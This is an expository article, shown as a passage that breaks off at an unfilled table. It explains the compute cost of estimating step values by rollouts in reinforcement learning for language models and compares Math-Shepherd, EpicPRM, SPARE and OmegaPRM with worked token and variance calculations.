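# The compute cost of estimating step values by rollouts in language-model reinforcement learning

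## How a step is valued by resampling, and how to count the cost

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a scoring rule marks each one, and an update to the model's weights makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score usually depends only on the final result, because a simple program can check it. A fifty-line solution then gets a single score, which doesn't show which lines helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

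One way to estimate the value of a step is to resample. The model finishes the solution many times from just before the step and many times from just after it, and the difference between the two success rates estimates the step's value. This method needs no human labels or second model, and more attempts make the estimate more accurate. However, the model has to generate text for every attempt, and for long solutions the total is very large.

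### From one score to a value for every step

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software samples one. The model, viewed as a rule for choosing the next token, is called the *policy*. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a loop: the current policy generates responses, a checker scores them, and an optimiser updates the policy, which then generates the next batch.

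A *prefix* is the prompt plus the part of the response written so far. A *rollout* is a continuation that the model samples from a prefix to the end of the response. A checker then scores it, here with 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The *step value* of a prefix is the probability that the current policy reaches a correct answer when it continues from that prefix. The *step advantage* is the step value after a step minus the step value before it. Depending on the design, a step may be a line of working, a sentence, or a *segment*, which is a run of consecutive tokens treated as one step regardless of meaning.

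Suppose a model is asked to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are multiples of neither 2 nor 5. It writes the solution below, and the true value of each step is as shown.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2. The multiples of 2 add up to 2,550, the multiples of 5 to 1,050. | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
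| 3. The multiples of 10 are in both lists, so their sum, 550, goes back in once. | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| 4. 5,050 − 2,550 − 1,050 + 550 = 2,000. | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 |

Ten rollouts from just before step 3 would produce about four correct answers. Most of the other six would subtract both lists without correcting for the overlap and answer 1,450. Ten rollouts from just after step 3 would produce about eight correct answers, with arithmetic errors in the other two. Step 3 therefore roughly doubles the chance of a correct answer, but the final score of 1 does not show that this step made the difference.

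Real solutions show a similar pattern. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method that resamples during training, lists the advantage of each line in a solution about the vertex of a parabola. The two lines that complete the square have advantages of 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six have zero.

Training weights each token's update by its advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage's size. Subtracting the value before the step does not change the average update, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. The subtracted number depends only on the prefix, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one whatever the model's parameters are, so a push of equal strength on every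 token cancels on average. The subtraction changes only how noisy the update is, and the step value is a good choice because it removes much of the noise.

### What the comparison holds fixed

The step value before step 3 is an average over everything the policy might have written there, including the actual third line. The advantage is therefore a counterfactual comparison between how solutions turn out on average after the actual line and how they turn out across the lines the model might have written from the same prefix. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, stresses that such a comparison is meaningful only once its terms are fixed. Changing the set of alternatives, the model that finishes the solutions or the scoring rule changes the quantity being defined.

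So a step's value depends on the policy as well as on the mathematics. A stronger model would account for the overlap without help, so step 3 would have almost no value for that model. Estimates are *on-policy* when the rollouts come from the current version of the model, and they become outdated as training changes it.

Zhang also states that the sample difference is an unbiased estimate only if both sets of continuations start from the same restored state. Most software restores the state by feeding the prefix back into the model as a new prompt. This works in exact arithmetic because, as *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains, the model's internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they are the same whether the model generated the prefix or read it. In practice, the restored state can differ from the original in two ways.

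The first concerns storing rollouts as text. The same string can break into tokens in more than one way. For example, many vocabularies contain "The" as well as "T" and "he". A program that stores the text and encodes it again may therefore give the model a token sequence it never produced. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, decoded and re-encoded rollouts from four models and found changes in up to 5.2% of rollouts but at most 0.08% of tokens. Storing the token IDs instead of the text avoids this problem.

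The second is rounding. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on what else is in the batch and on whether the model is processing a prompt or generating tokens, and a different order gives slightly different sums. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on grade-school maths problems. At tokens where the model's second choice was fairly close to its first, Matteson compared continuations from the two choices. Each comparison was run three times, twice from the stored state of the original generation and once after re-feeding the prefix. In the main runs, with four rollouts per choice, re-feeding changed the sign of the estimated difference (positive, zero or negative) in 33.8% of the cases where any run gave a nonzero figure. The two runs from the stored state differed in sign in 15.1% of those cases. Across six configurations, the rate of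 sign changes was 14 to 28 percentage points higher with re-feeding than between the two stored-state runs.

Most of the changes were moves to or from zero, and the average error was indistinguishable from zero, so quantities that pool many steps are largely unaffected. The excess also disappeared when Matteson switched to processor routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. For maths problems, then, the errors from re-feeding have a known fix. Models that use tools are harder to handle because, as Zhang notes, restoring the model's state does not restore a web page or a database.

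### The token bill

Let a response have L tokens in M equal steps, and let K be the number of rollouts from each prefix. The calculation needs a value at M prefixes: the bare prompt, and the prefix after every step except the last. (After the last step the response is complete, and the checker has already scored it.) From the prefix that contains j steps, a rollout has about L × (M − j)/M tokens left to write. Summing over j from 0 to M − 1 gives L × (M + 1)/2, and so

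extra tokens ≈ K × L × (M + 1)/2.

For a short solution with M = 10, K = 9 and L = 300, the rollouts total 9 × 300 × 5.5 = 14,850 tokens, about 50 times the length of the response. For a long one with M = 100, K = 9 and L = 16,000, they total about 7.3 million tokens, about 450 times the length of the response. The second case is realistic, since Zhang puts typical responses at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and at 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics.

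The formula assumes that each rollout is about as long as the rest of the original response. If rollouts that have gone wrong tend to continue to the length limit, the actual compute is higher than the formula gives.

With steps of a fixed size, doubling the length of a response roughly quadruples the number of extra tokens, because there are twice as many steps and the rollouts are about twice as long on average. In the extreme case, where every token is valued separately, M equals L, and even the 300-token solution would need about 406,000 extra tokens. This is why practical systems value steps or segments instead.

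The *rollout budget* is the number of rollouts, or of generated tokens, that a system allows per prefix, per prompt or per training update. By the formula, a system needs a smaller budget if it lowers K, values fewer prefixes, or chooses prefixes near the end, where little remains to generate. It can also save through *tree reuse*, which uses one rollout for several estimates, or for both an estimate and a training example. The formula leaves out this saving because it counts separate rollouts for every estimate.

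### How many rollouts an estimate needs

A rollout from a prefix with step value V scores 1 with probability V and 0 otherwise. The variance of one score is V(1 − V), and the variance of the average of K independent scores is V(1 − V)/K, which is largest at V = 0.5. With K = 9, the standard error at V = 0.5 is √(0.25/9), or about 0.17.

A step advantage is the difference between two such averages, so their variances add and the standard error rises to 0.24. Most advantages in real solutions are small, so this estimate is crude. Even the advantage of the invented step 3, which doubles the chance of success, would be just under two standard errors above zero at K = 9. A true advantage of 0.1 could not be distinguished from zero. For 0.1 to equal two standard errors, the standard error of the difference must fall to 0.05, which means 2 × 0.25/K = 0.0025 and K = 200. With K = 200, the 300-token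 solution requires 330,000 extra tokens and the 16,000-token one about 162 million. Kazemnejad and colleagues used 256 rollouts per prefix to compute reference values for checking other estimates, which leaves a standard error of about 0.03 on each value.

The advantages of neighbouring steps also share an error, because the value estimate at the prefix between them counts positively for the first step and negatively for the second. If that estimate comes out too low, the first step looks worse than it is and the second looks better. Kazemnejad and colleagues give an example consistent with this. In a solution that adds a fraction and a whole number, two consecutive lines, both routine and correct, get advantages of −0.3 and +0.4. They remark that neither line is meaningfully wrong or insightful. The model may really have been more likely to make a mistake at that point, or the estimate between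 the two lines may have come out low by chance.

Training can work with far fewer than 200 rollouts per prefix because each update sums the contributions of thousands of steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that the resulting gradient is unbiased for any number of rollouts per prefix K, even K = 1, so estimates that are too high and too low tend to cancel in the sum. Suppose a useful kind of step, which adds 0.1 to the value each time, appears at 100 places in a batch. Measuring that gain at one place with a standard error of 0.05, half the gain, takes 400 rollouts, 200 from before the step and 200 from after it. Spreading the same 400 rollouts over all 100 places, at K = 2, gives an average with the same standard error. It also samples 100 different situations, which is better for learning than measuring one of them precisely.

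The noise cancels only if the estimates are summed unchanged. If a rule keeps only the steps above some threshold, noise that would have been harmless leads to wrong choices. Matteson selected the tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in either direction. In the main runs, two identical passes produced sets with an overlap of 0.84 (1 would mean the same set), and re-feeding the prefix lowered the overlap to 0.68. This kind of noise matters for a *process reward model*, a learned model that scores each reasoning step. Its training labels often come from rollouts, and if the labelling rule has a cut-off, using a small K causes steps near it to be mislabelled.

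### Tokens, arithmetic and hours

So far the unit of cost has been the generated token. Two other units matter, and they can rank the same methods differently.

A model processes all the tokens in a prompt in parallel, but when it generates, it must finish one token before it can start the next. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), reading a prompt consists of large matrix multiplications that keep the hardware's arithmetic units busy. Generating a single response leaves those units mostly idle, because the model's weights must be fetched from memory again for each token. When the model generates many responses at once, each fetch is shared among them.

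The software keeps a *KV cache*, the stored intermediate results for tokens already processed, so that the model can continue a prefix without reprocessing it for every new token. The cache is large. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model that needs roughly 320 KiB per token. A 16,000-token prefix would then occupy about 5 GiB, and nine rollouts with a private copy each would occupy nine times that. Larger batches do not entirely remove the memory bottleneck, because each response has its own cache to fetch. Each training update makes the old caches useless because, as Gholipour and colleagues note, a cache is valid only for the weights that produced it.

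The model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If it rereads the prefix from scratch for every rollout, it reads K × L × (M − 1)/2 tokens, excluding the prompt, and the total read and written is K × L × M. For the short solution, that is 12,150 tokens read and 14,850 written, so counting only generated tokens would miss nearly half of the arithmetic. *Prefix sharing*, which means processing a prefix once for all the continuations that start with it, removes most of the reading but doesn't change the number of generated tokens.

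*Wall-clock time*, the elapsed time on stated hardware, follows neither count closely. Reading 12,150 tokens takes much less time than writing them. Rollouts from different prefixes do not depend on one another, so they can run in parallel, and extra ones may add little delay on hardware with spare capacity. But they cannot start until the response they branch from exists, and an update that needs all of them must wait for the slowest. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports a training step with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which half of the responses finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last one took about 123. The final 1% of responses therefore determined how long the whole batch took, while adding little to its token count.

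Generation is usually the largest part of a training step, even without estimating step values. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured it at 65% to 72% of training-step time. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements from 70% to over 90%, and found 49% and 58% on their own workloads, with the higher figure for longer responses. According to *SortedRL* (2026), generating one batch typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

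Kazemnejad and colleagues report generating up to 30,000 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight Nvidia H100 processors. This speed gives a rough time estimate for the two worked cases, assuming 512 responses per batch. The short case needs 7.6 million extra tokens per update, which would take a little over four minutes to generate. The long case needs 3.7 billion, which would take about 34 hours at this speed, and longer in practice because the larger caches would slow generation. A run of several hundred updates would be practical in the short case but not in the long one.

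Gholipour and colleagues warn that tokens, processor-hours, money and elapsed time are "not interchangeable", since a method can cut one while raising another. They propose measuring the resources needed to reach a fixed accuracy, which also accounts for methods that use fewer resources per update but need more updates. Published results seldom allow this comparison. They show both faster generation and less generation needed for learning for only 12 of the 80 methods in the survey.

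### Two ways of not paying

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does not estimate a value for each step. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and every token in a response gets the same advantage, (score − group mean)/(group standard deviation). If three of eight responses are correct, each token of those three gets +1.29 and each token of the other five gets −0.77. In the invented solution above, the sum 5,050 would get as much credit as the remark about the overlap. The group mean is itself an estimate of a step value, but only for the bare prompt, and it requires no extra compute for generation because training needed the responses anyway. However, if all the responses in a group get the same score, the policy learns nothing from them and the compute used to generate them is wasted. Wang and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 among the models trained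 with GRPO or a variant of it. Zhang judges that uniform credit works reasonably well for single responses of a thousand to ten thousand tokens, and poorly for agents that take dozens of turns.

The older alternative is a *critic*, a learned model that predicts the step value directly, without rollouts. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the standard method before GRPO, trains one alongside the policy. The critic usually starts as a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number, and it is trained to predict the score that the response eventually received. One pass over a finished response gives a value at every token, so the compute hardly depends on M and no extra text is generated. However, the critic is a second large model to hold in memory and train. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for a critic with 7 billion parameters at 112 GB,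 or 16 bytes per parameter, including the optimiser state. The added memory and training are worthwhile only if the predictions are close to the true step values, and they argue that PPO's critic does not predict those values accurately on reasoning tasks.

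## Labelling every step by brute force in Math-Shepherd

A critic learns only from the final scores of whole responses. A more direct approach is to measure steps by rollouts first and then train a model on the measurements. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, December 2023) took this approach to build a process reward model without human labels. It uses the simplest possible method, running the same number of rollouts for every step of every solution. Newer methods label steps with less compute, and many report their savings relative to *Math-Shepherd*.

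### The procedure

Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion and a 13-billion-parameter model on two standard training sets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They then sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH.

A model called the *completer* then wrote eight rollouts from the prefix ending at each step, and a program compared their answers with the known one. The completer was LLemma-7B, a mathematics model that the researchers had fine-tuned on an enlarged version of the same problem sets.

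There are two ways to turn the eight results into a label. The *soft label* is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer. The *hard label* is 1 if at least one rollout reaches it and 0 otherwise.

In the invented solution about the multiples of 2 and 5, the values after the four steps were 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. A completer with the same success rates would give soft labels close to these numbers, and subtracting neighbouring labels would recover the advantages. A prefix with a value of 0.4 produces at least one success in eight rollouts 98% of the time, so the hard labels would almost always be 1, 1, 1 and 1 and would not show that step 3 raised the value.

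### How the number of rollouts changes a label

If a prefix has step value V under the completer, at least one of K rollouts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − V)^K. The table gives this probability for three values of V, along with the mean and standard error of the soft label at V = 0.1.

| K | Hard label is 1, V = 0.01 | Hard label is 1, V = 0.1 | Hard label is 1, V = 0.5 | Soft label, V = 0.1 |
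|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 34% | 94% | 0.10 ± 0.15 |
| 8 | 8% | 57% | 99.6% | 0.10 ± 0.11 |
| 16 | 15% | 81% | over 99.9% | 0.10 ± 0.08 |

More rollouts make the soft label more precise without changing its average, but they also make a step more likely to pass the hard label's test. With K = 4, a step with a 10% success rate usually fails, and with K = 16 it usually passes. With enough rollouts, every step passes if the completer has any chance of reaching the correct answer from it.

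Such a step may have a low success rate because it is correct but the problem is hard, or because it is wrong but the completer occasionally repairs the mistake. Only the correct step should pass, but raising K makes both more likely to pass.

Wang, Li and colleagues compared the automatic labels with their own hand labels for 160 GSM8K steps. With the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 as the completer, hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time at K = 4, but agreement fell at larger K. They attribute the fall to wrong steps being labelled correct. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as K grew, but reward models trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well. The final system used hard labels because a language model can learn them as a choice between two special tokens, with no change to its architecture.

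The 86% comes from easy problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested hard labels at K = 8 on PRM800K, a set of human step labels for solutions to MATH problems. Across seven completers, the hard labels agreed with the human labels only 61% to 67% of the time. Xie, Xu and colleagues found that neither a stronger completer nor a larger rollout budget eliminated the disagreement.

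### What the labels cost, and how often one pays

The published figures allow a rough token count. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Math-Shepherd's solutions average 6 to 7 steps, with roughly 32 to 46 tokens per step. Labelling runs eight rollouts from the end of each step except the last, so a solution with 6.5 steps of 40 tokens requires 8 × 5.5 = 44 rollouts. These average about 130 tokens, half the length of the solution. The total is about 5,700 tokens per solution, and 19 million rollouts or 2.5 billion tokens for the whole set.

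At the previous section's speed of 30,000 tokens per second, this would take about a day. Labelling is this fast only because the solutions are short. Labelling the same number of 16,000-token solutions, with 100 steps each, would require about 2.8 trillion tokens, which would take nearly three years at the same speed.

Wang, Li and colleagues list the compute needed for rollouts first among their method's limitations. They add that rollouts still cost far less than human labelling, and they expect faster inference software to reduce that cost. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) reimplemented the method in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* and found that it needed 38.8 times as many arithmetic operations as an outcome reward model, which learns from one label per solution.

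Training with the step labels raised accuracy about two percentage points more than training with an outcome reward model. Wang, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B by PPO with a reward at the end of every step, and its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with an outcome reward model reached 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH.

The labels have to be computed only once. After that, scoring all the steps of a response takes a single pass of the reward model, whereas estimating values from the current policy requires the same amount of computation again at every update. In the short worked case of the previous section, those estimates took 7.6 million extra tokens per update, so the 2.5 billion tokens used for labelling would cover about 330 updates, roughly one training run. The labels therefore save little computation if they serve only one run, and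 more if they are reused for a second run or by other groups. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a model on the Math-Shepherd labels more than a year after their release. The solutions can also be reused without the original labels. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a new set of 80,000 solutions taken from Math-Shepherd and scored again by a different method.

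### The labels describe the completer

Reusing labels in this way assumes they remain valid for a different model. A Math-Shepherd label is based on LLemma-7B's attempts to complete a solution from a prefix. Wang, Li and colleagues used the resulting reward model to train LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, whose success rates from the same prefixes would have differed from LLemma-7B's and changed during training.

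In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how the completer's ability distorts the labels. They ran four completers on ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first error. On problems that a completer seldom solved, it often failed even after correct steps, so the labels placed the first error too early. On problems that strong completers usually solved, they tended to recover from the first error and fail only after a later one, so the labels placed the first error too late.

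Wang, Li and colleagues found that larger completers gave better labels, and that labels were much worse when the completer had not been trained on the questions. In both findings, the target is the correctness of a step. If the target is instead the step value of a particular policy, a completer trained on the question will overestimate that value for a policy that was not.

This distinction also explains some of the criticism of rollout labels. Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, by rollouts and by having a 72-billion-parameter model judge each step. They tested the resulting reward models on ProcessBench, using an F1 score that combines accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions. The model trained on rollout labels scored 40.1, the one trained on the judge model's labels scored 46.5, and a third, trained on far fewer human labels, scored 56.5. But the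 model trained on rollout labels was slightly better than the other two at picking the best of eight solutions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rollout labels train a model to predict future success, whereas a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct.

Future success is the right quantity for credit assignment, but the labels measure it for a model other than the one being trained. One result in *Math-Shepherd* may reflect this. Before PPO, using the reward model to choose among 256 of Mistral-7B's solutions gave 37.3% accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH, against 35.1% for a majority vote. After PPO, the reward model gave 41.1% and the vote 42.3%. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved policy. The comparison doesn't show whether the labels were outdated or the reward model was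 too weak. Fresh labels would address only the first problem, and each new set would take as much compute as the old one.

PRIME, a later method, avoids a separate labelling stage. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), it derives step rewards from final results and keeps updating the reward model with the policy's own rollouts.

### Adding rollouts until enough succeed

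A fixed K gives easy and hard problems the same number of rollouts. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, March 2025) proposes setting the number by difficulty. Its method, EpicPRM, starts with 16 rollouts from the bare prompt and adds more until at least ten have succeeded, with a limit of 72 in the paper's cost comparison. A problem the completer solves 63% of the time needs about 16 rollouts, and one it solves 20% of the time needs about 50. Below a success rate of about 14%, the method usually reaches the limit before the tenth success.

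Sun and colleagues also label steps differently. They divide the estimate after a step by the estimate for the bare prompt and mark the step as wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. A 10% success rate after a step therefore counts as good on a problem that the completer solves 12% of the time, but as bad on one that it solves 80% of the time. The ten-success rule suits this label because, if the method reaches ten successes, the standard error of the bare-prompt estimate stays below about a third of the estimate.

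Sun and colleagues compared the cost of finding the first error in 800 wrong solutions:

| Method | Prefixes checked | Rollouts | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step in order, 48 rollouts each | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary search, 48 rollouts each | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| EpicPRM | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

Much of the 64% total saving in tokens comes from binary search, which checks fewer prefixes and is the subject of the next section. The methods in the last two rows check nearly the same number of prefixes, so the differences between them (47% fewer rollouts and 36% fewer tokens) come mostly from varying the number of rollouts. The saving in tokens is probably smaller because the method cuts rollouts mainly on easy problems, where they are short.

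The baseline of 48 rollouts is also six times Math-Shepherd's K of eight. EpicPRM still uses about 28 rollouts per prefix checked, so it gets precise labels with less compute than the baseline but needs more rollouts per prefix than Math-Shepherd. Building the full set of 50,000 labelled steps took about 260 hours on four Nvidia A100 processors. The labels were better than Math-Shepherd's. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35.5 on ProcessBench when trained on them, compared with 26.6 when trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and 41.1 with human labels.

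EpicPRM does not hold all labels to the same standard of evidence. On the hardest problems, the estimate in the denominator may rest on only a few successes, and an error there affects every label in the solution. Sun and colleagues based the threshold of 0.5 on an inspection of 1,000 steps, and they lacked the resources to test how other thresholds would affect the labels.

Ma and colleagues instead set the number of rollouts at each prefix according to the uncertainty there. Their method starts with 6 rollouts and allows up to 32. It used about 20 where the estimated value was between 0.4 and 0.6, but only about 7 where it was below 0.2 or above 0.8. This is close to the allocation that gives equal precision under the variance formula V(1 − V)/K, which is 2.8 times as many rollouts at V = 0.5 as at V = 0.1. On hard problems, such as those with a 10% success rate, EpicPRM uses its maximum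 number of rollouts while Ma and colleagues' method stops early, because a ratio needs a small relative error and a soft label needs only a small absolute error.

A smaller completer reduces the compute further. Ding and colleagues used one with 1.5 billion parameters and ran rollouts only for wrong solutions to problems that it usually solved. They estimated that this took 6% of the inference compute of ordinary rollout labelling, but it leaves the hardest problems out of the training set.

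### Reading the solution against a reference

*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) labels steps without rollouts. It gives a language model the problem, a reference solution and the solution to be labelled. In one response, the model names the parts of the reference that each step matches, explains its judgement and marks the step as correct or incorrect. A step may match several reference steps, or several steps may together match one.

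On MATH, with the same hardware for both methods, SPARE used an average of 4,591 tokens and 15.5 seconds per solution, while rollout labelling in the style of Math-Shepherd used 10,569 tokens and 40.5 seconds. The difference should grow with solution length, because the compute for a single reading rises roughly in proportion to the length of the two solutions, while the compute for rollouts from every step rises with the square of the length.

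SPARE and rollouts were almost equally accurate when checked against human labels. SPARE was right on 87.5% of GSM8K steps and 76.2% of MATH steps, compared with 87.3% and 76.4% for rollouts. The tests covered only 30 GSM8K solutions and 56 MATH solutions, so they could not detect a small difference. The two methods made different mistakes, with SPARE accepting too many wrong steps and rollouts rejecting too many correct ones. SPARE's leniency carried over to the reward models trained on its labels. One with 3 billion parameters accepted 89% of the correct MATH solutions in ProcessBench but found the first error in only 16% of the faulty ones.

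SPARE needs a good written solution for every problem, whereas rollouts need only the final answer. Rizvi and colleagues tested it with clean reference solutions and left noisy ones to future work. They also give examples in which the model ignored the reference or stopped grading before the end of the solution.

SPARE does not estimate a probability of success, which is a larger drawback for reinforcement learning. It would mark all four lines of the invented solution as correct, so adding up the numbers from 1 to 100 would get the same label as noticing the overlap.

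## Binary search and stored rollouts in OmegaPRM

Math-Shepherd runs rollouts from every step of a solution, even steps long after the solution went wrong. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, describe OmegaPRM, a Google DeepMind system that uses binary search to find only the first error and keeps the rollouts as starting points for further searches. They report 75 times as many labels as brute force for the same compute, though binary search alone accounts for only about a factor of four.

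### Halving a wrong solution

The search starts from a solution with a wrong final answer. The model writes k rollouts from the midpoint. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. It repeats this test at the midpoint of the remaining part until only one step is left. The algorithm labels that step "incorrect" and treats the steps before it as correct. Later steps need no label, since earlier research suggested that a process reward model learns enough from the steps up to the first error.

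Luo and colleagues illustrate this with an eight-step solution. A quarter of the rollouts from the end of step 4 succeed, so the search moves to the later steps. Half of those from the end of step 6 succeed, so it moves later again. None from the end of step 7 succeed, so step 7 contains the first error.

Each test halves the number of places where the first error can be, so a solution with M steps needs log₂ M tests. With k rollouts per test, that is k × log₂ M rollouts, while brute force needs k × M. OmegaPRM uses k = 8 and aims for 16 segments per solution, ignoring line breaks and meaning when it divides the text. That gives 4 × 8 = 32 rollouts instead of 128. The saving in tokens is similar. If the first error is equally likely to be in any segment, the rollouts average half the solution's length L, so binary search generates 16L tokens, compared with about 60L for brute force.

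About half of this saving comes from ignoring everything after the first error. Checking the 16 segments in order and stopping at the first failure would test 8.4 prefixes on average, using about 67 rollouts. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, where solutions averaged ten steps, binary search reduced tests per solution from 5.3 to 3.3, which is log₂ 10. The saving was larger in tokens than in rollouts, because a search in order starts with the shortest prefixes, which need the longest rollouts.

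Binary search saves more on longer solutions. With 100 steps, it needs about 7 tests, compared with 99 for brute force. Finding one error in each of 440,000 solutions of 16,000 tokens each would take about 200 billion tokens, or eleven weeks at the speed assumed earlier. Labelling every step at that speed would take nearly three years.

Sun and colleagues also tried to choose a better starting point. In 22,000 wrong solutions, they found that errors come early on hard problems and late on easy ones. Their search therefore starts a quarter of the way through the solution on hard problems and three quarters of the way through on easy ones. This and their other changes reduced the number of tests by only 3%. They attribute the small reduction to the solutions being short.

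Binary search has two disadvantages that the number of rollouts does not reflect. It must run its tests one after another, because each result determines the next prefix. Brute force can run all its rollouts at once, so it would finish a single solution sooner on hardware with spare capacity. Binary search also leaves most steps without a measured value. For example, the invented solution about the multiples of 2 and 5 has no error to search for, so binary search would never measure the gain from noticing the overlap.

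### Growing a tree from the failures

OmegaPRM stores the k rollouts from each test, which plain binary search discards after counting the successes. A failed rollout, joined to its prefix, is another wrong solution, and a later search can look for the error in it.

The stored prefixes form a tree with the question at its root. The tree resembles the one in Monte Carlo tree search, the method that the Go program AlphaGo used to explore promising moves. A Go position has at most 361 moves, but a language model can write an unlimited number of next steps, so OmegaPRM treats the k sampled rollouts as the available moves.

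Only rollouts from prefixes with mixed results, where some attempts succeeded and some failed, enter the pool for later searches. To choose among them, the algorithm adds two scores. The first is

Q = α^(1 − V) × β^(length/500),

where V is the estimated value of the prefix, length is the rollout's length in tokens, α is 0.5 and β is 0.9. A 500-token rollout scores 0.83 if seven of the eight attempts from its prefix succeeded, and 0.49 if only one did. Length matters less, since doubling the first rollout to 1,000 tokens lowers its score only to 0.74. The formula thus favours wrong answers that begin from promising prefixes. Luo and colleagues expect a reward model to learn most from these, because they contain mistakes that the policy should have avoided.

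The second score stops the algorithm from returning to the same few prefixes. It is 0.125 × √(total visits)/(1 + visits to this prefix). After 25 visits in total, an unvisited prefix gets 0.63, one visited once gets 0.31 and one visited twice gets 0.21. The rollout from the seven-in-eight prefix would then still rank above one from an unvisited one-in-eight prefix if the seven-in-eight prefix had been visited once, but not if it had been visited twice.

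After each search, the algorithm adds the tested prefixes before the error to the tree, stores their rollouts and values, and increases the visit count of the prefix it selected. Unlike AlphaGo, OmegaPRM does not pass results back up the tree to refine earlier estimates, so each value is estimated from only eight rollouts however large the tree grows, with a standard error of up to 0.18. The algorithm stops working on a question after 100 searches or when the pool is empty.

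### What the 75-fold figure counts

For the same compute, Luo and colleagues obtained 200,000 "data points" by brute force and 15 million with OmegaPRM, or 75 times as many. They do not define "data point". If binary search accounts for a factor of four, reusing rollouts would have to account for the remaining factor of about 19.

Reusing a stored rollout saves sampling a new starting solution, but that is only one rollout in 33. It saves more by letting the search start partway through a solution. A stored rollout that begins at the midpoint leaves eight segments to search, which takes three tests with short rollouts and about 6L tokens. Brute force over a whole solution uses five times as many tokens per labelled segment. If the stored rollout begins three-quarters of the way through, the factor rises to 7.5, which is still far from 75.

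The rollout count is another reason to doubt that the comparison is like for like. If each brute-force data point is one labelled step, the 200,000 points took 1.6 million rollouts. With the same number of rollouts, OmegaPRM would have produced more than nine labels per rollout, but a full binary search uses 32 rollouts to label at most 16 segments.

The numbers fit much better if the two methods count data points in different units than if they are read literally, though this is a reconstruction from round numbers. If the brute-force points are whole solutions with 16 segments each and the OmegaPRM points are single segments, the budget is 25.6 million rollouts. That is enough for 800,000 binary searches and up to 12.8 million segment labels, which is close to 15 million. Each of the 12,000 training questions would get about 67 searches, within the limit of 100. On this reading, brute force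 produced 3.2 million segment labels and the real saving was 4.7-fold, almost all of it from binary search.

*MM-PRM* (2025) independently applies OmegaPRM to 10,000 mathematics problems with images, allowing up to 1,000 rollouts per problem, and obtains about 747,000 step labels, or at most about 13 rollouts per label. By comparison, the literal reading of the 75-fold figure would require 75 labels per problem from only eight rollouts, the number used in a single test at k = 8.

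Label counts from different projects are hard to compare for the same reason. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) also uses binary search, on about 553,000 wrong solutions, and reports 773,000 annotations. That is 1.4 annotations per solution, far fewer than one per step.

Even a correct count of labels would overstate how much a model can learn from a tree. Labels from one tree share a question and often most of a prefix, so a thousand of them are less varied than a thousand labels from different questions. They can also share errors, because a mistaken estimate at an early prefix affects which parts later searches examine. Luo and colleagues trained their reward model on a random tenth of the 15 million points.

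### Accuracy of the reward models

Luo and colleagues tested the labels by weighted majority voting. A model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and a reward model's scores set the weight of each solution's vote. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with reward models trained on different labels. MATH500 is a 500-problem subset of the MATH test set.

| Labels behind the reward model | MATH500, Gemini Pro | MATH500, Gemma 2 27B | GSM8K, Gemini Pro | GSM8K, Gemma 2 27B |
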